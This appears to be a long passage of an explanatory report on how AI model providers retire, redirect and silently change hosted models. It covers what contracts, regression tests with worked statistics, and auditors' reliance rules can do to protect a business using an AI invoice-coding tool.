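| Google | None for stable models; 2 weeks for previews | gemini-2.0-flash: 3.5 months; gemini-3.7-flash: none | Google may discontinue any API at any time without liability |
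| Mistral | 6 months; 1 month for models not generally available | mistral-large-2411: 3 months | "Reasonable" notice before discontinuation, with no number of days |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: only the removal date is known | No guarantee of stability unless an order form contains one |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None of the study's models retired | Termination on 30 days' notice; no mention of the 60 days |

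Facchini coded the passages alone, with help from a language model, so nobody has tested whether a second reader would agree. But the published coding table gives the web address of every passage, so others can check the coding.

The stated notice periods come from documentation, which the provider can edit at any time. Facchini found no contract that guarantees a stable model or a fixed period of notice. Mistral's terms come closest, but a customer who wanted more than three months' notice would have to argue about what "reasonable" means.

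### How well the promises held

Facchini could compare the notice a provider gave with the notice period it had stated in two cases, and in both the provider gave half the stated period. Mistral announced the retirement of mistral-large-2411 on 27 February 2026 and withdrew it on 31 May. OpenAI announced on 14 October that it would shut down gpt-4.1 on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not give a reason. A customer started a thread on OpenAI's community forum about the shutdown "without required notice".

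Two cases are too few to show that providers usually fall short. OpenAI currently lists twelve upcoming retirements of general-purpose language models. Eight, including gpt-5, o3 and gpt-5.1, come with the full six months' notice. OpenAI announced the other four, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, on 14 October with less notice. It kept to its policy in two of the three rounds of announcements.

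The recommended replacement and the shutdown date can both change after the announcement. OpenAI previously recommended gpt-5.6-sol as the replacement for gpt-5 but now recommends gpt-6.1-sol, so a vendor that already tested gpt-5.6-sol may have to test again. In an email that a customer posted on the forum as *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI gave 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for one of its speech models, gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20. That date is now 6 January 2027.

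A vendor can monitor OpenAI's model shutdown dates automatically, much as Siemens monitored its SAP settings. Unlike most checks on a purchased model, this needs no statistics. OpenAI's API can return a list of models with an optional field for each one's shutdown date. Software could read this field every night and raise an exception when a date appears, changes or comes within 90 days.

Anthropic has consistently kept its current promise on notice, but it promises less notice than it used to. *Model deprecations* lists six models whose retirement dates Anthropic announced in 2026, each with 60 to 62 days' notice. In *Model Deprecations*, an older version of the page whose latest entry is from September 2024, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice for all but its oldest models. It also guaranteed that each new model would be available for at least a year after launch.

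The older page listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a guarantee until June 2025. Anthropic honoured the guarantee, but in August 2025 it announced the model's retirement with 76 days' notice. A company that had chosen the model partly for the promised six months' notice would have had to rearrange its testing. It should at least have saved a copy of the page, although that would not have made the promise a contract.

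Google is the hardest of the large providers to plan around. It released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026 and gemini-3.8-flash on 2 September. On 8 October it announced that requests for the older model were now going to the newer one, eight weeks after the older model's release. A vendor could have compared the two during the last 36 days of that period, but Google had not warned that time was short. Also on 8 October, Google redirected gemini-3.5-flash, which it had recommended in June to customers who were losing gemini-2.0-flash.

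Even a direct assurance did not last long. On 18 September, Google limited access to its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users but said the models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash 45 days later, on 2 November, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* from Releasebot, which collects software companies' announcements. It redirected requests for both models on 1 December. Requests for 2.5 Pro now go to gemini-3.8-flash, which does not accept some of the old request settings.

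Google will redirect gemini-4-argon on 15 December, nine weeks after its release and with 14 days' notice. The replacement, gemini-4-carbon, can use more tokens on complex tasks, so customers may pay more and wait longer for each answer.

### An error message or a different model

When a provider retires a model, requests for the old name can either fail or go to another model. On Anthropic's API they fail with an error, so the invoice tool would stop working, the clerks would code invoices by hand, and the vendor would hear about it within the hour. After a redirect like Google's, the tool would keep working, and the accounts department would probably not notice that its invoices were going to a different model from the one its spring baseline describes.

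A redirect may well be the better choice for a shop's chatbot, because customers still get answers. But a company that relies on a test result can manage an outage on a known date more easily than a change that nobody sees. If the provider redirects, the vendor can get the same protection by comparing the model name in each response with the one it requested. This works only if the response names the new model, and Facchini found that Google disclosed the October redirect in its changelog but not in the response.

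### Cloud hosts and vendors with their own dates

Many companies buy models through Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud, where the model provider's own retirement dates may not apply. GPT-4o, for example, had four end dates. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February but left the API unchanged. According to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, Microsoft set 31 March as the retirement date for standard deployments on Azure and 1 October for other types. On OpenAI's own API, two dated versions of GPT-4o will run until 14 January 2027.

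Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard Azure deployments to begin on 9 March, 22 days before the retirement date. A vendor that had planned to finish testing by the end of March could have found its product already using a different model. Microsoft also warned in 2025 that some models have only a retirement date, with no deprecation period before it, and that fine-tuned models follow a separate schedule.

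AWS sets its own retirement dates for the Claude models it sells through Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft Foundry follows Anthropic's dates, but Anthropic promises retirement emails only to customers of its own API and tells cloud platform users to check the dates themselves. A vendor that moves from Anthropic's API to a cloud host might therefore stop getting warnings without realising it.

Google Cloud's rules differ from those of Google's Gemini API. Under the policy in force in May 2026, Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out. It blocks new access to the model one month before that date, and requests made after retirement typically return an error. An outside auditor who opens an account in the final month to repeat the spring test on the old version could therefore be unable to run it. The auditor would have to arrange access earlier or use the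 vendor's account, which would make the test less independent.

Google Cloud sometimes gives customers more time before it retires a model. In September 2026, it postponed the retirement of one image model from 2 October to 15 March 2027, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

Smaller hosts can give much less notice. DigitalOcean emails customers 14 days before it retires a model, though it may adjust that period for models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Pioneer, another host, deprecated several Claude models on 11 August 2026 and stopped serving them on 14 August. One of them was Opus 4.8, which Anthropic does not plan to retire before 28 May 2027.

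During those three days, however, every response from a deprecated model on Pioneer included a deprecation marker and a link to the replacement. This is close to what Facchini wants from the large providers. The vendor's software can act on such a marker immediately, whereas an email may go to someone who has left the company.

The vendor can also switch models before it has to. Retell AI (2026), which sells AI agents for phone calls, set 25 May 2026 as the date for moving its customers automatically from Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models. It had little choice about the first two, because Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash a week later and Anthropic retired Sonnet 4 three weeks later. But Google did not redirect Gemini 2.5 Flash until December, so a Retell customer who relied on Google's schedule would have expected the change six months too late.

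### What a pinned version leaves free to change

Pinning a version protects a buyer from some changes, but only until the version's retirement date and only for part of the system. Facchini found that four of the six companies offered pinned version names. Only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model itself won't change, and that promise doesn't cover the servers and filters around it.

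On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government applied export controls to the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic added a safety filter before the model returned on 1 July, and this filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

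When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. A vendor that has pinned Fable 5 can therefore get some of its answers from another model. If the vendor doesn't record these notifications, its test results will mix the two models, and a change in the score could come from either.

The available settings can also change. The newest version of Anthropic's API no longer accepts a temperature setting, and in older versions its recent models already rejected any value except the default. A vendor that had set the temperature to zero to get more consistent account numbers would lose that setting when it moved to a newer Claude model. B3IT, the monitoring method that depends on temperature zero, could not run as designed on those models.

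A provider can always give notice before retiring a model because it chooses the date. The notice contains the model's name, the date and usually a recommended replacement, so customers can easily check whether the provider kept its promise. But they can't tell from the notice how the replacement will handle their invoices.

Notice of changed behaviour would be more useful, but a provider can't warn customers about faults it hasn't found, such as those in Claude's servers in 2025. It also can't test a planned change on every customer's documents. In Facchini's documents, retirements and redirects have dates, but changes to how a provider serves an existing model often do not.

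A buyer could reasonably ask for a dated notice that says which component has changed, without forecasting the effects. Anthropic gave such a notice for Fable 5 and also named the kind of work most likely to suffer. If the manufacturer's provider reported a change in how the model reads images, the manufacturer could retest the model on scanned invoices the same day and leave the electronic ones for the next scheduled test.

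### What a buyer can ask for in a contract

Facchini analysed standard terms, but a large customer may be able to negotiate better ones. Together AI's terms allow for a stability guarantee in an order form. OpenAI invites customers to ask its sales team about dedicated capacity, which sometimes lets them keep using a model after its shutdown date. Negotiated contracts are usually confidential, so it is hard to know how often vendors agree to such terms. But the providers' published dates show which promises a vendor could keep.

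Suppose the manufacturer asks its vendor for 60 days' notice of any new model. If the vendor uses Claude, Anthropic gives it about 60 days' notice. The vendor could meet the manufacturer's request only by passing that notice on the same day, before testing or even choosing a replacement. If the vendor uses Google's Gemini API, it might get 14 days' notice or none.

The vendor could more safely promise to forward any notice from the provider within two working days and, separately, to give 30 days' notice of the changes it controls, such as a new system prompt or a move to another host. The second promise is more valuable because the manufacturer cannot learn about those changes from any public changelog.

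The manufacturer also needs a period to run both versions. Thirty days would include one month-end, when the accounts department handles its most unusual invoices. OpenAI's usual six months' notice makes this easy to arrange. Anthropic's 60 days' notice leaves 40 days for customers if the vendor spends 20 on its own tests. Google's notice may arrive too late, so the vendor should start comparing the versions as soon as a new model comes out.

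The manufacturer should keep the test set and the baseline in its own files so that they also remain available throughout the overlap. A provider's testing service may close during that time. OpenAI scheduled its service, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026.

Providers object to long overlaps because of the cost. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A provider that releases a model every two months serves six at a time if it keeps each for a year, and twelve, at about twice the cost, if it keeps each for two years. Google cited capacity when it restricted the Gemini 2.5 models, and OpenAI has said that retiring old models improves reliability and makes choosing a model simpler.

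These reasons are plausible, although they come from companies that benefit if customers accept them, and Anthropic gives no figures. They also justify much less than the providers' current practice. When Google released gemini-3.8-flash on 2 September, it could have announced that it would redirect the older model on 8 October. That would have given customers five weeks' notice without requiring Google to run the older model any longer.

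A right to roll back to the old version is useful while both versions are available, but the vendor can't restore the old model once the provider shuts it down. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models and has kept one retired model, Opus 3, available as an early experiment. Neither step gives customers a right to use an old model.

A vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can promise much more, because nobody else can withdraw the model. A vendor that uses a hosted model can still promise to restore an old prompt or return to a previous host. If the hosted model is shut down, the contract could instead require the vendor to pay for extra human checks until the new model passes the agreed test.

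OpenAI's terms let a customer leave after a material reduction in functionality, but the two sides could argue at length about what is material. The manufacturer could avoid that argument with its own vendor by writing the test into the contract. For example, the contract could let it leave and recover its prepaid fees if the average of three runs fell below 470 correct invoices out of 500 and the vendor did not fix the problem within 30 days.

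The vendor would want to see the invoices before agreeing to this, because the manufacturer's answer key might contain mistakes. But it could then tune its tool to those particular invoices. They could agree to give the vendor a similar practice set and have an outside accountant hold the real one.

A customer's right to veto any model change is the hardest clause for a vendor to accept. If one customer out of 200 refuses an update, the vendor has to maintain a separate version for that customer, which becomes impossible once the provider shuts down the old model. A veto could also delay an urgent safety fix, and it wouldn't have helped when Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 on the day of the government's order.

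A right to postpone is more realistic. The manufacturer could delay a planned change until shortly before the provider's shutdown date, unless the vendor has to fix a security problem or obey a legal order. The vendor should then have to give the reason in writing within a few days. Otherwise, a vendor could use the exception for ordinary updates, and the manufacturer would know little about the reason, just as OpenAI's customers know little about why they got three months' notice for gpt-4.1.

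## Testing an update before relying on it: a worked example

If the manufacturer's contract gives it 30 days with both versions of the invoice tool, it can run them on the same invoices and compare the results. Many software teams leave this too late. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied almost 4,000 code changes on GitHub in which programmers replaced a retired model. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date, when programmers generally could no longer run the old model. In a somewhat larger set of such changes, only 4.5% of the programmers' notes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. Some programmers may have tested without mentioning it, and commercial vendors may be more careful than these open-source projects.

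### The same 1,000 invoices, twice

The figures in this example are invented. The manufacturer has enlarged its test set to 1,000 invoices and added more of the difficult kinds, so the scores are lower than in spring. It runs every invoice once through each version of the tool, with the same prompt and settings.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 40 | 920 |
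| Old version wrong | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The new version gets 40 invoices wrong that the old one got right, but the score falls only from 920 to 915, or half a percentage point, because 35 other invoices are newly right. If the manufacturer handles 10,000 similar invoices a month, about 400 of them will be newly wrong, and the clerks don't yet know where to look for them.

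Researchers call a newly wrong case a "negative flip". *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measures such flips as a share of the cases the old version got right. In this worked example, that is 40 of 920, or 4.3%.

### How much worse is acceptable?

The manufacturer can't insist that every update be an improvement, since the provider will shut down the old model anyway. It can instead test for what statisticians call non-inferiority, meaning that the new version may be worse than the old one, but by less than a margin fixed before anyone sees the data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses this definition with a margin of two percentage points for accuracy, and recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action costs much more than a human review. Suppose the manufacturer also chooses two points, or 20 extra errors per 1,000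 invoices.

The measured drop of 0.5 points is well inside the margin, but another 1,000 invoices would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much the figure would typically vary. Both versions coded the same invoices, so it depends almost entirely on the 75 invoices on which only one version was right:

standard error = √(40 + 35 − (40 − 35)²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.0087, or about 0.87 points

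If the manufacturer had tested each version on different invoices, the standard error would have been about 1.23 points. The manufacturer would have needed roughly twice as many invoices per version to get the same precision as testing both versions on the same invoices.

The last step is to work out how large the true drop could plausibly be. There are two common ways to do this, and here they give opposite answers:

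- The lower end of a one-sided 95% bound is −0.50 − 1.645 × 0.866 = −1.92 points. This is inside the margin, so the update passes.
- The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is −0.50 − 1.96 × 0.866 = −2.20 points. This is outside the margin, so the update fails.

The one-sided rule would pass an update that is exactly two points worse about 5% of the time, and the two-sided rule about 2.5% of the time. Both rules are defensible. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) uses the one-sided bound to compare a new model with an existing one, while *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) requires the whole two-sided interval to lie above the margin. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a three-point margin and a 90% bound. A vendor that chooses its rule after seeing the results can nearly always find one that its update passes. The contract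 should therefore fix the margin, the rule and the number of invoices before anyone runs the new version.

A third rule, from *AgentAssay* (2026), would give a third verdict. It counts a test as inconclusive if the test finds no significant drop but was too small to detect one reliably. *AgentAssay* treats the two sets of results as separate samples, which gives this test only about an even chance of detecting a two-point drop. If the company requires an 80% chance, the result is inconclusive. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired results like these, gives a p-value of about 0.64 for 40 against 35, which is not significant. But a test with very few invoices would also usually find no significant difference, so this result doesn't show that the update made no difference.

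Strict rules also reject good updates. Suppose the new version is just as accurate as the old one, but on about 75 of every 1,000 invoices, one version is right and the other is wrong. The one-sided rule would still reject the update about a quarter of the time, and the two-sided rule about a third of the time. With the original 500 invoices, the one-sided rule would reject about half of such updates. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulations of its own release test, which blocked 24% to 49% of unchanged versions or sent them to review. A failed test should therefore lead first to a closer look or a larger sample. In this example, about 1,280 invoices with the same error rates would have passed the two-sided rule.

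Small losses can add up even if every update passes. After four updates that each made the tool half a point worse, it would be two points worse than at the start. The manufacturer should therefore also compare each new version with the first baseline and set an absolute minimum, such as 900 correct invoices. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that "no worse than baseline" arguments have a related weakness, because often nobody formally certified the baseline.

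### Which invoices went wrong

The count gives every error the same weight, although confusing two kinds of office expense matters much less than choosing an account that leads to a wrong tax claim. The manufacturer could give minor errors a weight of 1, serious ones 5 and severe ones 20. Suppose the 40 newly wrong invoices contain 24 minor errors, 12 serious ones and 4 severe ones, for a weighted total of 164. Suppose also that the update corrected 30 minor errors, 4 serious ones and 1 severe one in the 35 newly right invoices, for a total of 70. The update adds only five errors overall, but by these weights it adds more than twice as much harm as it removes.

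However, most of the statistical uncertainty in this comparison comes from the five severe cases, so one more or one fewer could change the conclusion. The 45 invoices that both versions got wrong need checking too, because a minor error may have become a severe one. It is simpler to have a separate rule that someone must investigate every new severe error. Showing that severe errors are rare takes many invoices. *R-BED* reports that it takes 299 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

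The errors may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 invoices are from foreign suppliers, and that 18 of these are newly wrong and 4 newly right. Accuracy on foreign invoices has dropped by 9.3 points, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 15.3. On the other 850 invoices, it has risen by about one point. The manufacturer could accept the update but send every foreign invoice to a clerk until the vendor fixes the problem.

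*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) recommends this middle level between single cases and the overall score. A single failure may not mean much, and the overall score doesn't identify what has gone wrong. The method divides a test set into slices of related cases and starts with the slices where performance is most likely to have dropped. In experiments on software that repairs code, this order found the affected slices earlier than random order did.

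The manufacturer should choose its groups before the test, because anyone who searches through enough of them will find one that got worse by chance. It also needs realistic limits for small groups. If the two versions differ as often within a group as they do in the full set, the group needs about 510 invoices to pass the two-point rule, even when its score hasn't changed. With 150 foreign invoices, the manufacturer needs a wider margin or a larger sample.

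### How common are newly wrong cases?

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on commercial models. In July and August 2026, Xu and Wu put 900 public test questions on specialist knowledge, difficult mathematics and following instructions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant.

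Xu and Wu compared each pair of models on each of the three tests. In the six comparisons where the average score rose, the newer model still did reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions. In mathematics, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4, doing reliably better on 17% of the questions and reliably worse on 6%. When Xu and Wu randomly shuffled the answers between the two versions, their method found practically no reliable changes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But they chose tests on which the models still made mistakes, so a tool that gets nearly every invoice right would probably show fewer changes.

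Some regressions concern only the format of the answer. On the instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when the marking ignored small differences in format. The manufacturer should use the same format rules in its test as in its accounts software. Otherwise it may pass an update whose answers the software rejects.

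Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied a task closer to invoice coding, in which a model with a fixed prompt grades how relevant a text is to a search query, from 0 to 3. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often than version 3.1 did, but with one of the prompts it got wrong 5.7% of the grades that version 3.1 had got right.

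Whether an update helps can also depend on the prompt. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, exact agreement on one set of queries fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. A vendor may therefore need to revise its prompt before judging a new model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering product, includes prompt adaptation in the move to a new model and uses the old model as the benchmark for acceptable quality. After revising the prompt, the vendor should run the final test on invoices it did not use for the revision.

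Yu and colleagues also tested both models involved in Google's October redirect from gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Across the four combinations of prompt and query set, exact agreement changed by −1.4 to +1.6 points. The sudden switch would have had a small average effect on this task, although individual grades could still have changed.

Sheng and Lu trace the idea of counting these cases to two papers from 2021, one on image recognition and one on language software. In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues developed an add-on to make new models more consistent with old ones, which reduced negative flips by up to 40%. A buyer of a finished model can't use such a method, because the provider has to apply it during training.

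Sheng and Lu looked in six updates of open-weight models for signs, such as low confidence or a large shift in the model's probabilities, that would predict which cases go wrong. None worked for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain in only one of the three examples they discuss, because the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one had answered correctly. Most of these signals require access to the inside of the model, and the fallback requires an old model that still runs, so the buyer of a hosted invoice tool has no good substitute for testing it on known invoices.

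### Running each invoice more than once

Some of the manufacturer's 40 newly wrong invoices may be due to chance. Xu and Wu examined this effect by drawing one of each model's 50 answers to each question. In these single runs, 175 results went from right to wrong. Across the full set of answers, only 87 of these were reliable regressions, and in eight cases the new model was reliably better. The single runs also missed 115 of the 202 reliable regressions.

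*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found the same two problems in a smaller open-weight model. A single run missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes it flagged were noise. The list of 40 invoices is therefore a good place to start an investigation, but it probably includes some false alarms and leaves out some real regressions.

An easy first check is to run the old version twice and compare the results. If 15 invoices go from right to wrong between the two runs, a similar number of the 40 could be ordinary variation. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) tests its own release check in a similar way, looking at how often it raises an alarm when nothing has changed and how small a regression it can detect. With the amount of traffic its developers had, the check could detect only large regressions.

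With a bigger budget, the manufacturer could run each invoice five times on each version, which takes 10,000 calls. It would average the five results for each invoice on each version, subtract the old average from the new one, and calculate the standard error from the 1,000 differences. It must not treat the calls as 10,000 separate invoices, for the same reason that Facchini had to treat names rather than calls as the units. Repeating an invoice improves the estimate for that invoice but adds no new suppliers or layouts to the sample.

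*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) uses a stricter score, which counts a case as a pass only if all of its three to five runs succeed. An invoice that the tool codes correctly 90% of the time would pass all five runs only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). This score suits work that has to be consistent, but it is lower than ordinary accuracy, so the company must use the same number of runs to calculate the old and new scores.

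### What a regression attestation should contain

A statement that "the new version passed our regression tests" would be true of the invented update under the one-sided rule, but it would tell the manufacturer almost nothing. A useful attestation would contain at least the following:

| Item | What the vendor would write here |
|---|---|
| Version | The tool's release number, the host, and the model names requested and returned |
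| Settings | The reasoning level, filters and other options, and a fingerprint of the prompt |
| Test set | 1,000 invoices, their fingerprint, how someone selected them and who prepared the answers |
| Rule | A two-point margin and a one-sided 95% bound, fixed before the first run |
| Results | 920 before and 915 after; 40 newly wrong and 35 newly right; lower bound −1.92 points; number of runs and dates |
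| Known regressions | Foreign invoices down 9.3 points; four new severe errors |
| Tester | Name, employer, who paid for the test, and any earlier attempts |
| Expiry | A new model, prompt or host, an unexplained alarm, or 90 days, whichever comes first |

The test-set fingerprint is a short code that a standard program calculates from the file of test invoices. Changing even one character in the file produces a different code, so the manufacturer can check that the vendor used the agreed invoices both times. The code doesn't reveal the invoices or show that the answers are correct. If the vendor hands over the fingerprint before the test, it can't later drop the invoices that the new version got wrong without changing the code.

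The signature should cover the failures as well as the score. "Known regressions" is the most useful item in the table because the manufacturer can act on it immediately, but it is also the item a vendor has most reason to leave vague. A contract could require the vendor to report how many cases in each agreed group the previous version got right and the update gets wrong, even when the update passes overall.

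Xu and Wu's published archive is a good example of the evidence that should support the vendor's signature. It contains the request settings, raw answers, returned model names, dates and scores, so others can rescore the answers without rerunning the models. A vendor couldn't publish its customers' invoices, but it could keep the same kinds of records for an auditor. The auditor may still want more than the vendor's signature, such as an independent report on the vendor's controls.

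Providers usually publish much less than this when they release a model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) says that release notes describe general improvements but rarely disclose regressions or provide data that software could check. One exception is Anthropic's warning that the new filter on Fable 5 would block more harmless programming requests. A provider can't report results for a prompt and invoices it has never seen, but it could publish the public test questions that its new model gets wrong and the old one got right. Two outside researchers have already done this for three OpenAI models.

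### Who should hold the test set

A vendor that holds the test set can tune its tool to those invoices even without bad faith. A programmer who sees the 40 newly wrong invoices will naturally adjust the prompt until the tool gets them right. The score might then rise from 915 to 955, while the error rate on new invoices stays at 8.5%.

A test set held by the manufacturer stays secret only until the first test, because the invoices pass through the vendor's software. The manufacturer could mix them with ordinary invoices to make them harder to spot, and give the vendor results by group instead of a list of failures. But the vendor needs some examples to repair the tool. A sensible compromise is to share a few of the failed invoices, exclude them from later scores, and replace them with similar new ones.

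The invoices it releases are still useful. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, each failure from live use is added to a permanent list of test cases, and no one may drop a failing case just to get a release through. The vendor can keep such a list and run it before every update. But a list of past failures isn't representative of the manufacturer's invoices, so its score doesn't estimate the live error rate. To estimate that rate, the manufacturer needs a separate random sample that the vendor hasn't seen.

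Who runs the test also matters. *R-BED* distinguishes four levels of independence: the team that built or operates the system, a separate team under the same management, an internal function with its own reporting line, and an outside party with no commercial stake in the result. It does not accept the first level alone for claims where a failure could cause serious or irreversible harm. For an invoice tool, the manufacturer's internal audit department would usually be enough. An outside tester makes more sense when a vendor has hundreds of customers who could share the cost, though each customer would still need a small sample of its own invoices tested.

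### When to test again

An attestation needs rules for when it stops being valid. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls for rerunning a fixed set of tests after any change to the provider, model version, prompts or ranking of retrieved documents, or after a major update to the documents themselves. For the invoice tool, a new chart of accounts would count as a major update, because an answer that was correct before might no longer exist.

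The Evidence Validity Register in *R-BED*, from November 2026, is a more detailed proposal. For each test result, the company records the exact configuration, the date, the owner, a review date and the parts of the system on which the result depends. It marks each part as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a part changes, the size of the change determines what happens to the evidence:

| Size of the change | To a critical part | To a relevant part | To a peripheral part |
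|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review the result | Nothing to do | Nothing to do |
| Minor change | Rerun the test | Review the result | Nothing to do |
| Major change | Discard the result | Rerun the test | Review the result |

In a review, a person confirms that the result still holds. If the test has to be rerun, the company can keep using the system until a stated deadline but can't rely on the old result for new decisions. If the result is discarded, the company can't rely on it at all, and whoever authorised the system has to reconsider that decision. In the invoice example, the model is a critical part, so a major new model would invalidate the spring test. It would not affect a test showing that the accounts software sends every invoice above €10,000 to a clerk, because that control doesn't depend on the model.

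This would save a lot of unnecessary testing, but the table works only if someone can judge the size of a change. OpenAI described its repair to GPT-5.4's image encoder as a fix for a small bug. If the manufacturer therefore classed the repair as a patch, the register would require only a review, even though the repair might change how the tool reads every scanned invoice. *R-BED* allows companies to tighten the table, and a buyer of a hosted model should probably retest after any change to a critical part.

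If a vendor won't disclose its components, the record lists no dependencies, and the register requires a retest after any change larger than a patch. This gives the vendor a reason to disclose them, since a customer that knows which parts matter needs to retest after fewer updates. The register does not account for the way many small patches can add up to a large change. *R-BED* leaves companies to set their own limit, and a scheduled test every quarter would serve the same purpose.

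The register also misses any change that nobody reports. The endpoint monitors described earlier can partly fill this gap if the company retests after an unexplained alarm.

All of *R-BED*'s thresholds and deadlines are proposals. Its author, the independent researcher Vishal Kumar Srivastava, has tried the table only on an invented refund system. Nobody has yet shown that companies can keep such records at a reasonable cost, or that doing so prevents errors.

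*R-BED* also lists two triggers that don't require any change to the tool. One is an incident or a near miss, such as a clerk stopping a large payment booked to the wrong account. The other is giving the system more authority. If the manufacturer lets the tool post invoices without a clerk's approval, a two-point margin that was reasonable when someone checked the results may be far too generous.

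## An AI tool inside financial controls: when an auditor can rely on it

Suppose the manufacturer does give its invoice tool more authority. From January, the tool posts every invoice up to €10,000 directly to the accounts, and a clerk still checks the larger ones. The company's shares trade in New York, so management must assess the company's financial controls every year, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether they were effective on 31 December. The auditor tests the tool in March, when it codes 480 of 500 invoices correctly. On 8 October, the model provider redirects the tool's requests to a newer model, as Google did that day in 2026 with two of its Gemini models.

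The auditor works under *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing controls over financial reporting. The PCAOB regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

The auditor gives one opinion on the controls and another on the accounts. The opinion on the controls concerns a single date, and the evidence for it can come from less than the whole year, so a thorough test of the new model in November and December might be enough. For the opinion on the accounts, auditors often check fewer individual invoices if the controls are good, but then they need evidence that the controls worked throughout the period they are relying on. A November test of the new model provides no evidence about January to September, and the old model could no longer be tested after 8 October.

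### Does the tool matter to the accounts?

An auditor can ignore a control if its failure could not reasonably lead to a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to investors. If the tool confuses travel with office supplies, the company's profit stays the same. Confusing repairs with building costs is more serious because a repair is an expense in the current year, while building costs go on the balance sheet as an asset.

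Suppose the tool posts 10,000 invoices a month without a check, worth an average of €2,000 each, or €20 million in total. If the new model wrongly books 4% of this value as building costs instead of repairs, it overstates profit by €800,000 a month, or about €2.2 million between 8 October and the end of the year. If the auditor considers an error of €2 million material, the audit should cover the tool. If none of the company's controls would catch such an error in time, the company has what the PCAOB calls a material weakness, and the auditor can't report that its controls are effective.

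The auditor also needs to know how far management relies on the tool. Under COSO's working definition, a company relies on an AI system when it uses the system's output as part of its evidence that a financial control works. In COSO's example of reliance, an AI system matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and management approves the entries after looking only at the AI's output. If an employee repeats the matching for all or some of the entries and records the review, COSO does not count this as reliance.

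By that definition, the manufacturer relies on the tool for every invoice up to €10,000. COSO then expects the manufacturer to document the prompt, the configuration and the model version, and to keep enough evidence to show that the control works. The accounts department has the prompt, configuration and model version only if its vendor supplies them. The definition does not bind auditors, who may define reliance differently, but it gives a buyer good reason to ask for these records before the year begins.

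### Carrying an old test forward

The PCAOB allows auditors to reuse an earlier test of a fully automated control, a practice it calls "benchmarking". For example, an auditor might test a rule in the accounts software that holds every invoice above €10,000 for a clerk, and record the result as a baseline. A year later, the auditor can skip that test if the company has good general controls over who can use its programs, how it changes them and how it runs its computers, and if the auditor keeps testing those controls. The auditor must also verify that the rule has not changed since the baseline.

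The benchmarking paragraphs concern tests from the year before, so strictly speaking the March test could serve as a benchmark only in next year's audit. If a test was done earlier in the same year, the auditor has to decide how much more evidence the remaining months require, and a significant change since the test means more is needed. In both cases, the March result is much weaker evidence if the tool has changed.

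The PCAOB also lists features that make a control more or less suitable for benchmarking. The comparison below applies these features and the two conditions to the €10,000 rule and the hosted model.

| What the auditor looks for | The €10,000 rule | The hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Effective controls over changes, access and operations | The auditor can test them at the company | The vendor and the provider operate most of them |
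| Proof of no change since the baseline | The setting and its change log | No proof before 8 October, and a known change on that date |
| A match to one defined program | Yes | The result depends on the vendor's software, the prompt, the filters and the model |
| Few changes from one period to the next | Usually | Some providers release a new model every few weeks |
| A reliable record of program dates | Often available | A model name, and sometimes a fingerprint |
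| Reliable files and parameters behind the control | One limit | The prompt, the settings and the list of accounts |

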